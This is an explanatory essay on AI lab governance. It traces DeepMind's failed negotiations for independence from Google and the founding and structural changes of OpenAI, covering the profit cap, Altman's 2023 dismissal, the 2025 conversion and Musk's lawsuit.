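DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, or about $660 million. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted about seven and a half years. It would probably have run out sooner, since DeepMind's losses were growing and an independent laboratory would have had to buy the computing power that Google supplied. The founders could not take the company with them if Google refused to sell. They could resign and hope that their colleagues would follow, but DeepMind's code and patents would have stayed with Google.

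Under a 2018 plan, DeepMind would have received $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year. That annual sum was more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss and would have let the company plan its research without going back to investors every year or two. This plan also collapsed.

Alphabet's founders were divided. Page favored a spin-out, while Sergey Brin distrusted outside panels. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* on the forum LessWrong adds that within DeepMind, Suleyman pushed hardest for the safety board but lacked the political skill to get it. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reports that Suleyman was on leave by August 2019, after controversy over some of the projects he led.

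### Two panels that closed in 2019

While these private talks continued, Google and DeepMind publicly tried more modest forms of oversight. DeepMind had begun working with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, and in 2016 it appointed a panel to review that work, including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. The members first met that June, planned to meet four times a year and were to publish an annual statement. Suleyman promised they would be unpaid and "free to speak publicly about what we're doing".

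This panel had most of what the safety board lacked: its members were publicly known, it met, and its subject was a product already in use. But it was attached to DeepMind's health unit, and in November 2018 Google announced that it would move the unit's main team into its own health division. The following April, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was disbanding the panel, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Its members could criticize the company, but they had no say in whether the panel continued.

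Google's outside council lasted only about a week. The company set up the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 to avoid another backlash like the one over Project Maven, a Pentagon program it had worked on, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. The council was to have eight members and meet four times that year. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) lists military uses of AI and the help AI could give authoritarian states among the subjects the council would have considered.

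Thousands of Google employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They objected to her comments about transgender people and to her organization's skepticism about climate change, according to the extract from Piper's article published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, was also controversial. One member resigned, and Google canceled the council before it held any of its planned meetings.

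Brin's distrust of outside panels looks more reasonable after this. A panel meant to represent the public needs members with different politics, and some employees will find some of those members unacceptable. But the council was only advisory, so Google would have lost very little power by keeping it and replacing a member or two. Its cancellation is better evidence of how little the company needed it than of whether outsiders can oversee an AI laboratory.

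### How the talks ended

The negotiations continued in some form after the 2018 plan ended. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called them off, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarized in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The founders had suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had invested in DeepMind, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021).

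Oversight of DeepMind's future work went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives. In May 2021, Google announced plans to double its team studying the ethics of AI. It would pay for more advice and scrutiny from its own employees, but would not give outsiders the power to overrule it.

A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures within Alphabet over the years and was proud to have "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". This autonomy let DeepMind run its own research, but Google could still revoke it, and the founders had spent years trying to get an arrangement that Google could not revoke.

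### Why Google did not let go

DeepMind had the most bargaining power in January 2014, when two of the world's richest companies wanted to buy it. Its founders got Google to promise a board, but apparently did not settle who would sit on it or what it could do if Google disobeyed. After the sale, they had little to bargain with except the threat to leave. A seller who wants lasting control over a buyer has to write that control into the terms of sale and give someone outside the buyer the right to enforce them.

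DeepMind's success also made independence harder to obtain. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Each such result made AGI look nearer, which strengthened the founders' case for special controls, but it also made DeepMind more valuable to Google and therefore harder to give up. Any laboratory that waits for its technology to become dangerous before asking for independence will face the same difficulty, because its parent will by then have the most to lose.

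Alphabet could have agreed to the plan without breaking the law. Fortune (2023) quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, as saying that the company was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism but was legally obliged to serve its shareholders. Even so, the business judgment rule would probably have protected Alphabet's board if it had argued that a semi-independent DeepMind would keep scarce researchers who might otherwise resign.

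Page and Brin held a majority of Alphabet's votes, so they could have granted DeepMind this unusual concession to safety, but neither was prepared to press for it. Page favored the spin-out but was withdrawing from the daily running of the company, and Brin had doubts about part of the plan. In December 2019 both gave up their executive posts. Pichai, the main objector to the 2016 term sheet, was already chief executive of Google and now also took over Alphabet, which would have had to sign any new term sheet.

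Google also had reason to worry about the independent directors. They would have held the deciding votes over a business that cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with none of their own money at risk, and would have lost nothing by blocking a good product out of excessive caution. People worried about safety have the opposite concern, that a director who enjoys the position and depends on the company for information will seldom vote against it. The SpaceX meeting had already shown that distinguished outsiders might have rival interests. A legal duty to a stated mission, like the one a nonprofit's directors have, would have made clear what the independent directors were there to protect, but it would not have given them the information or courage to do so.

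Even if DeepMind's founders had won everything they asked for, much of Google's AI work would have remained outside the new controls. The nine directors would have governed DeepMind, but Google would still have controlled Google Brain. If the directors had withheld a model, Google could have tried to build a similar one in California. To bind Google itself, the founders would have needed limits on every AI laboratory it owned, which the reported terms did not include.

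### Hassabis's case for personal influence

Hassabis later told Mallaby that safety is not about governance structures. He thinks it is better for people who understand the dangers to have a say in the company's decisions. His experience gives this view some support. The safety board met once and the external council never met, and no public evidence shows that either changed a decision about AI.

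Hassabis's own influence grew in the meantime. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to "significantly accelerate" its progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis took charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and so gained authority over Google Brain, which the nine-director plan would have excluded. If he had left in 2017 or 2018, he would have had no say in how Google built its models.

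Google's money may also have helped. An independent DeepMind would have had to raise billions from investors who wanted a return, whereas Google could fund years of research from its advertising profits. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Axios asked Hassabis whether he felt pressure to make money from AI through means such as advertising. He replied that his team felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions". OpenAI, which was losing billions of dollars a year, was already testing advertisements.

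The weakness of his argument is that personal influence lasts only as long as the person's position. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Kavukcuoglu may be just as careful, but Google's management chose him and can replace him.

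Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a trusted insider is restraining the company or giving in to its pressures. Mallaby, who admires Hassabis, told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission. An executive in that position has to judge whether his own product is safe enough to release while a rival is about to overtake it. He may judge well, but no one outside the company has the information or the power to correct him if he does not.

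The record supports Hassabis's view less than it first appears to. Google could ignore or dissolve the bodies that failed. The nine-director company and the nonprofit structure would have been harder to override, but Google accepted neither, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. Their rejection does show that Google saw a difference between advice and control. If formal structures made no difference to what a company could do, Google would have had little reason to negotiate over them for years and then refuse.

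Hassabis still wants formal oversight from outside the company. He has proposed a standards body for the whole industry, to which developers would at first voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, an essay on LessWrong, welcomes the idea but argues that the body needs a regulator with binding powers behind it. It compares this arrangement to American finance, where an industry body called FINRA supervises stockbrokers and is itself overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A broker cannot close FINRA when its rulings are inconvenient, the way Google could close each of the panels that oversaw its AI.

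## Why was OpenAI founded as a rival to Google?

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, believed that Google was likely to build AGI first and could not be trusted to do so alone. While DeepMind's founders tried to restrain Google from inside the company, Musk and Altman decided to compete with it. In December 2015, they launched OpenAI with the engineer Greg Brockman, the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever and others, as a nonprofit laboratory to build advanced AI for everyone's benefit.

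Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, filed against the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in April 2026. The jury found that he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so its verdict does not settle whose account of 2015 is right. Both sides had reason to slant their testimony, since Musk now runs a competitor and OpenAI's leaders were defending their company and their jobs. The emails from 2015 and 2016 are better evidence because the founders wrote them before they fell out.

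### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

On April 28, 2026, Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favors humans over digital life. He said Page insulted him at a 2015 meeting where Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, as Roytburg reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026).

Two accounts from 2023 give more detail but disagree about the date. In the New York Times story *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) place the argument at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015, at a resort in California's Napa Valley, where the two men sat by a fire pit after dinner and some other guests gathered to listen. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, Isaacson (2023) places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party, also in Napa Valley.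 Thier (2023) reports in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* that Musk has also described late-night talks about AI safety at Page's house in Palo Alto. The two men may have had much the same argument several times.

If Page made the remark in 2013, it came before Google bought DeepMind and helps explain why Musk tried to stop the sale. If he made it in July 2015, it cannot be the origin of OpenAI, because Altman had proposed the laboratory in May and Musk had agreed to an outline in June, though it could still have strengthened Musk's commitment. The later date has somewhat better support, because Metz and colleagues interviewed two people who attended the 2015 party and Isaacson's chronology is unreliable elsewhere. He puts the safety board's meeting at SpaceX before Musk's May 2015 conversation with President Obama, but the board met that August.

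The accounts also differ on what ended Musk and Page's friendship. Metz and colleagues write that the two stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk told Isaacson that Page refused to see him because he had recruited Sutskever. If so, they fell out at least partly over hiring.

Page has apparently never answered the accusation in public. The remarks Thier quotes from him are about the friendship. In 2014 he said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called a worthy goal. That is hard to reconcile with indifference to human survival, though he was praising a friend's company and not discussing AI.

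### Digital minds as successors

According to Isaacson, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, which he saw as the next stage of evolution, and why consciousness would be less valuable in a machine than in a human. Metz and colleagues report that he expected people to merge with intelligent machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, with the best winning.

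Such a view rests on the idea that a being matters morally because it can think, feel and have aims, whatever it is made of. A digital mind with an inner life as rich as a person's would then matter as much as a person. Preferring humans merely because they are human would resemble preferring one's own race, a comparison philosophers had in mind when they coined the word "speciesism" in arguments about animals. People generally accept that their descendants will replace them, and someone who holds this view can think of digital minds as descendants too.

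Musk replied that human consciousness was precious and should be preserved. Another objection is that nobody knows whether machines can be conscious, and a world run by unconscious ones might contain nothing of value. The winners of a contest for resources also need not be conscious or kind. And even if digital minds matter as much as people, it does not follow that they may displace living people who have not agreed to it.

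An owner who would not see humanity's replacement as a disaster has less reason to spend money on preventing loss of control over AI. That was a fair reason to worry about Google, but Page did not run its AI research alone. Hassabis had warned Musk in 2012 that superintelligent machines were a threat to humanity's survival. According to Metz and colleagues, Google had also accepted DeepMind's conditions on military use and independent oversight, while Zuckerberg offered the founders more money but refused those conditions.

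### Altman's proposal

On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a start-up.

Altman's fuller plan followed in June and became Exhibit 5 at the trial, according to The Verge (2026). The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman proposed five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever that was not obvious. The researchers' financial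 rewards would not depend on what they built, which Altman thought would reduce the conflict of interest. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

In November Altman proposed a more specific safeguard, a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might endanger humanity. The researchers' contracts would mention the rule, but OpenAI's public announcement a few weeks later did not mention it. Even before OpenAI was founded, Musk suggested a for-profit structure. He objected to other parts of the plan and wrote that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

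Even if nobody could stop AI, the founders could have paid for safety research without trying to build AI first, or pressed harder for regulation. Isaacson writes that Musk urged Obama to regulate AI but concluded that the president would not act. Altman was preparing a letter about regulation, but he put starting a new competitor first and told Musk that the right plan was to release the letter once the laboratory was under way. He may have thought it would carry more weight coming from people who were building AI.

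### The launch, the money and Ilya Sutskever

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would create value for everyone rather than for shareholders, encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. The announcement originally said AI should be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", as reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and confirmed by MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The version now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible", which omits the announcement's one acknowledgment that spreading AI widely might be dangerous.

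OpenAI also announced that its funders had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce the larger figure to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, in total about a seventh of the amount announced.

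Musk testified that he gave $38 million to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), although he had claimed $100 million in a 2023 post. He conceded that he had spoken of committing up to a billion, as The Verge reported in *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), and said he gave less because he had lost confidence in the team. That explanation may be true, but it shows that the promise of financial freedom was fragile, because a laboratory that depends on a few donors has to keep their confidence, much as a company has to keep its investors'.

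Sutskever was the most important recruit. He and another student had joined Google with Geoffrey Hinton after Google won a 2012 auction for the three of them with a $44 million bid. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), he testified that he turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI. Thier puts his OpenAI salary at $1.9 million plus a starting bonus, so he gave up about $4 million a year, not counting the bonus. He now estimates his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, but in 2015 the nonprofit had no shares to give him.

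OpenAI had no shareholders to satisfy, but it was competing with DeepMind on pay from the start. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone who was joining. The next day OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers.

### Fear of AI, fear of Google and the wish to win

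There is good evidence that Musk sincerely feared unsafe AI. After Hassabis's warning, he invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. Isaacson reports that in 2023, when Musk was publicly attacking OpenAI, Altman called him a jerk but added, "I think he does really care." Altman's proposed rule on dangerous releases suggests that he also cared about safety.

But the founders wrote much more in their emails about hiring and computing power than about safety. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to be "in the business of building safe AGI": the best results in the field every year, more chips, more staff and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". A laboratory needs these things to win, but they make AI safer only if it matters a great deal who wins. OpenAI's researchers also worked on safety in those years, including on a 2017 project with DeepMind to train AI from human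 feedback.

Fear of concentrated power appears more consistently. While drafting the announcement, Musk wrote that the power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated", and Altman wrote that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". In February 2016 Musk told colleagues that it would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The Tech Emails Files lists a later email to Musk among the trial documents. It expresses a concern he shared, that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Altman testified that the founders thought no one person should be in charge of AGI, and they soon had to apply this principle to Musk.

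OpenAI's founders seem to have misjudged Hassabis, or at least not to have known that DeepMind's leaders were negotiating for a board on which neither they nor Alphabet would have a majority. Those negotiations were under way while Musk was writing about one mind ruling the world.

As for rivalry, Musk wrote in the same email that OpenAI had to hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind". Brockman testified that Musk wanted to beat Hassabis and did not like him, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk's case via Greg Brockman testimony* (2026). Brockman was a defendant in the case, so his testimony may be biased. Wanting to win also proves little by itself about Musk's motive, since anyone who thought a DeepMind victory would be disastrous would want to beat it too.

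Musk's later conduct is better evidence of his motives. According to OpenAI, he said when he left that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. In 2023, when OpenAI was plainly a match for Google, he founded xAI as a for-profit company. He told the court that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI shares that risk, Bloomberg reports. Fear of a Google monopoly could no longer explain starting a new laboratory in 2023, but distrust of OpenAI or a wish to be in control could.

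### How close was Google to a monopoly?

Musk has said that before OpenAI, DeepMind controlled about three-quarters of all AI talent, and he told the court that there was "no counterbalance" to Google, according to The Journal's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Altman testified that he almost did not start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead. In July 2017, when OpenAI had 600 of the graphics chips used to train AI, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000.

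However, Google was the clear leader but other rich companies were already competing with it, so the founders were wrong if they thought that nobody else would. Metz and colleagues report that Baidu, the Chinese search company, bid against Google to the end for Hinton and his students, and that Microsoft rejoined the bidding at $37 million before dropping out again. Facebook tried to buy DeepMind. It also offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year, according to a note on salaries that Brockman sent Musk.

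### Did a second laboratory make the danger worse?

Critics object that OpenAI helped create the race it was meant to prevent. In the simplest version of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk of disaster. Musk's emails about DeepMind are a good example of enmity. In February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind probably had more than a 10% chance of success within two or three years, and asked for "a high sense of urgency". He added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. If two laboratories both follow that advice, each will hurry to beat a rival that may not be close to success.

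OpenAI's founders thought a monopoly on AI would be worse than competition. According to Isaacson, at the dinner where they decided to start OpenAI, they concluded that many competing AI systems would be safer than a few under corporate control, because the systems would check one another. Brockman made the same argument in March 2016, writing that many agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

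This argument is more convincing about abuse of power than about accidents or loss of control. A second strong lab makes it harder for the first to dominate everyone else, but it could also make a catastrophic mistake of its own. Even against deliberate misuse, people with AI can check one another only if defending is about as easy as attacking. If one person could use a capable AI to start a pandemic, giving everyone else a capable AI would not help much.

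The founders did not fully accept the argument. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AGI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. Altman had planned to build the first general AI. If OpenAI did so and kept the science to itself, it would have the kind of power the founders did not want Google to have, so their case depended on OpenAI being a better guardian than Google.

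The case for leaving Google alone also has a weakness. In the racing models, a lone developer takes care because a disaster would hurt it as well. An owner who saw the machines that replaced humanity as worthy successors would not have that reason to be careful. Page's opinions therefore matter to the argument, but the public knows them only secondhand, mostly from Musk. Even a monopolist that prevented accidents could still use its power over other people, which was the founders' other fear.

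Without OpenAI, chatbots would probably have reached the public later. According to Metz and colleagues, Google hurried out its own chatbot, Bard, only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, although Google's earlier slowness could have been caution or a wish to protect its search business. Google's progress later led OpenAI to declare a "code red", according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*. OpenAI also led to more competitors, since its former employees founded Anthropic and Musk founded xAI. Three of the five leading American developers therefore trace back to the decision to counterbalance Google.

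The research would probably have advanced quickly without OpenAI. Three years before OpenAI was founded, companies were already bidding tens of millions of dollars for a professor and two students, and several of those companies could afford the chips. OpenAI more likely sped up and enlarged a race that had already begun.

There is less evidence on whether a Google monopoly would have been worse. Google's refusal to give DeepMind independent directors supports the founders' belief that Google would not willingly share control of AGI, but it does not show that Google would have been careless with the technology.

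The founders' reasoning can also justify any number of new laboratories. DeepMind's founders believed in 2010 that they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Musk and Altman then thought they could do better than DeepMind under Google, and Musk later thought he could do better than OpenAI. The judge in his lawsuit called it "ironic" that he was building a company in the same field despite the dangers his lawyers described, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). Building it was consistent with the founders' 2015 reasoning, but each new laboratory is one more that would have to agree to slow down before the others could safely do so.

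## What happened to OpenAI's mission once it needed capital?

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that donations could not pay for AGI. They learned this partly from training an AI to play the video game Dota 2. In June Ilya Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster of chips 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later he estimated that AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. The hardware might therefore cost some seventy times the roughly $135 million that donors ever gave the nonprofit.

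OpenAI has since changed its legal structure twice. Each change let it raise more money and altered what its investors could claim.

| Structure | Who can profit | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit, from 2015 | Nobody | The nonprofit's board |
| Capped-profit company under the nonprofit, from 2019 | Investors and staff up to a cap, then the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board, most of whose members could hold no stake |
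| Public benefit corporation under the nonprofit, from October 2025 | All shareholders without limit, including the nonprofit | Directors whom the nonprofit's board appoints and can remove |

### Musk's terms

In July 2017 Musk told Greg Brockman that a nonprofit had been right at the start but might no longer be. A month later OpenAI's program beat the world's best players in one-on-one games of Dota 2, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step. The founders then spent about six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

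Musk wanted to be chief executive, own more than half of the shares and appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever together would appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, when he would have about a quarter of the votes. But under his own rules, all but one of the existing directors had to approve each new director, so any two of his four appointees could have stopped the board from growing.

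On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it was a bad idea to create a structure that could make Musk the dictator instead. Musk had apparently argued that their freedom to resign would restrain him. They answered that once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter more than any individual, so resignations would do little to restrain him. DeepMind's founders were facing much the same problem at Google.

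The two men also criticized themselves, writing that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions and kept them from pressing Musk on control. They had joined a nonprofit to avoid that pressure, yet it affected their judgment before anyone owned a share in the new company. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* describes their doubts about Altman. They asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and said they had not been able to fully trust his judgment during the talks.

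Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". According to OpenAI, he proposed making it part of Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion. Sutskever and Brockman had already explained that Tesla's duty to its shareholders conflicted with OpenAI's mission. Musk left the board in February. That December he told his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

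OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, but the emails still damage both sides. Musk had been ready to drop the nonprofit form he later went to court to defend. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity", but he helped set up a for-profit company the next year.

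### How the profit cap worked

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its roughly 100 employees into a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled it. Investors could profit only up to a limit, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the limit for its first investors at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019).

An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out at the time. If the investor's share of the profits came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

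The profit cap would have mattered a great deal if AGI had made OpenAI one of the richest organizations in history, as its founders were planning for. It did little before then, because until their investment had paid off a hundredfold, investors had the same interest in rapid growth as shareholders in any other start-up.

OpenAI therefore relied on other rules to protect the mission in the meantime. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole investment. According to a message from October 2022 that OpenAI published, the board could also cancel all of the equity if safety required it.

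Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, less than four years after the lab was founded "as a valiant stand" against corporate control of AI (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). Later investors negotiated their own caps on their profits. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, far stricter than the original one. The post also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap would double in about four years and grow sixfold in ten, so an investment would have to grow faster than 20% a year for a long time before the nonprofit received anything.

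OpenAI also excluded AGI from its investors' deals, which Fortune (2024) noted might leave them with no return from it. This exclusion was the mission's strongest protection on paper, but it was also the one investors had the most reason to want removed as AGI seemed closer.

### Why the board could not dismiss Altman

The nonprofit's board used its most important power on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Sutskever and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, made the decision and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the authority to dismiss him, since OpenAI's structure let the board fire the chief executive if, for example, it felt that he was commercializing dangerous technology too fast (Fortune, 2023).

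Altman was back within five days. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. If they had left, the board would have controlled a charity with no researchers, and the staff would have been working for Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with a duty to its shareholders.

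Employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if Altman stayed away. But many employees may simply have thought the board was behaving badly, since it gave them almost no explanation. Fortune (2025) also blames the tactics of Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who apparently moved too slowly and failed to win over other key executives.

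Altman's dismissal may not have been about safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed it for the new board, reported in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. Toner later said that Altman had kept information from the directors and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A board that learns of a major release from social media cannot judge beforehand whether it is safe, so the breakdown of trust also bore on safety.

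Almost the entire board left after Altman's return. Investors had signed away their right to put profit first. But the board's authority also depended on employees who were free to leave and on a supplier with its own interests, and no charter could bind either of them.

### What the foundation gave up in 2025

OpenAI next proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then, after pressure from Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, it had already agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, according to the Delaware Department of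 Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The conversion took effect in October 2025 and abolished the profit caps. In exchange, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that under the old caps investors and staff would have received the first $500 billion of value and the nonprofit everything above that. If OpenAI ended up worth $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, while a 26% stake would give it $104 billion. If OpenAI ended up worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion under the caps, while the stake would give it $1.3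 trillion. With these numbers, the caps would have been better for the nonprofit at any value above about $676 billion. The nonprofit thus gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI built an enormously valuable AGI, the outcome the company was founded to prepare for, in exchange for a large fortune if OpenAI is less successful.

The OpenAI Foundation can at least spend its fortune sooner. Its share of the company falls when OpenAI issues new stock. After investors put in $122 billion in March 2026, the share was probably about 22%, though worth some $190 billion, according to estimates by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of OpenAI's critics that includes lawyers from two advocacy organizations. That month, the foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion within a year, about 0.5% of its stake's value.

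### The attorneys general's conditions

Jennings and Bonta let the conversion go ahead with conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. Ordinarily, directors of a public benefit corporation may balance the two.

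The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can stop the release of a model even if the company's own safety rules allow it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot join the board. The company must publish an annual report on its mission, and the foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in who controls the company.

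Critics doubted that the foundation would use these powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter offered some evidence in May 2026, when he testified that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Neither he nor OpenAI has given many details, so it is hard to tell whether these were difficult decisions or brief postponements with little effect on the company.

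The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. In September 2026, all of the foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten, including Altman, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two directors who joined in July run companies that are OpenAI customers. The conditions required OpenAI to have a second director who served only the foundation in place by late October 2026, and it had not named one by September. Not For Private Gain also found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff.

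Bret Taylor, who chairs both the foundation and the company's board, was asked in court who did safety research. He called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". It is reasonable for the company to do safety research, but the agreements with the two states depend on the foundation being more than a grantmaker.

The company it oversees also has larger bills to pay. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI promised, as part of the conversion, to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. OpenAI will have to earn or raise that money whatever its safety committee decides about any one model.

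### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in California, arguing that it had betrayed the purpose of his donations. He said he had given to a charity, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business that enriched them and Microsoft. OpenAI answered that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, had left when he could not control it, and was now using the courts against a competitor.

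After a three-week trial, the jury found on May 18, 2026, that Musk had sued too late. The time limit for such claims generally starts when a person knows, or ought to know, about the conduct, and Musk had known about the for-profit company from the beginning. OpenAI says it sent him the 2019 announcement before publishing it, and that he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the company.

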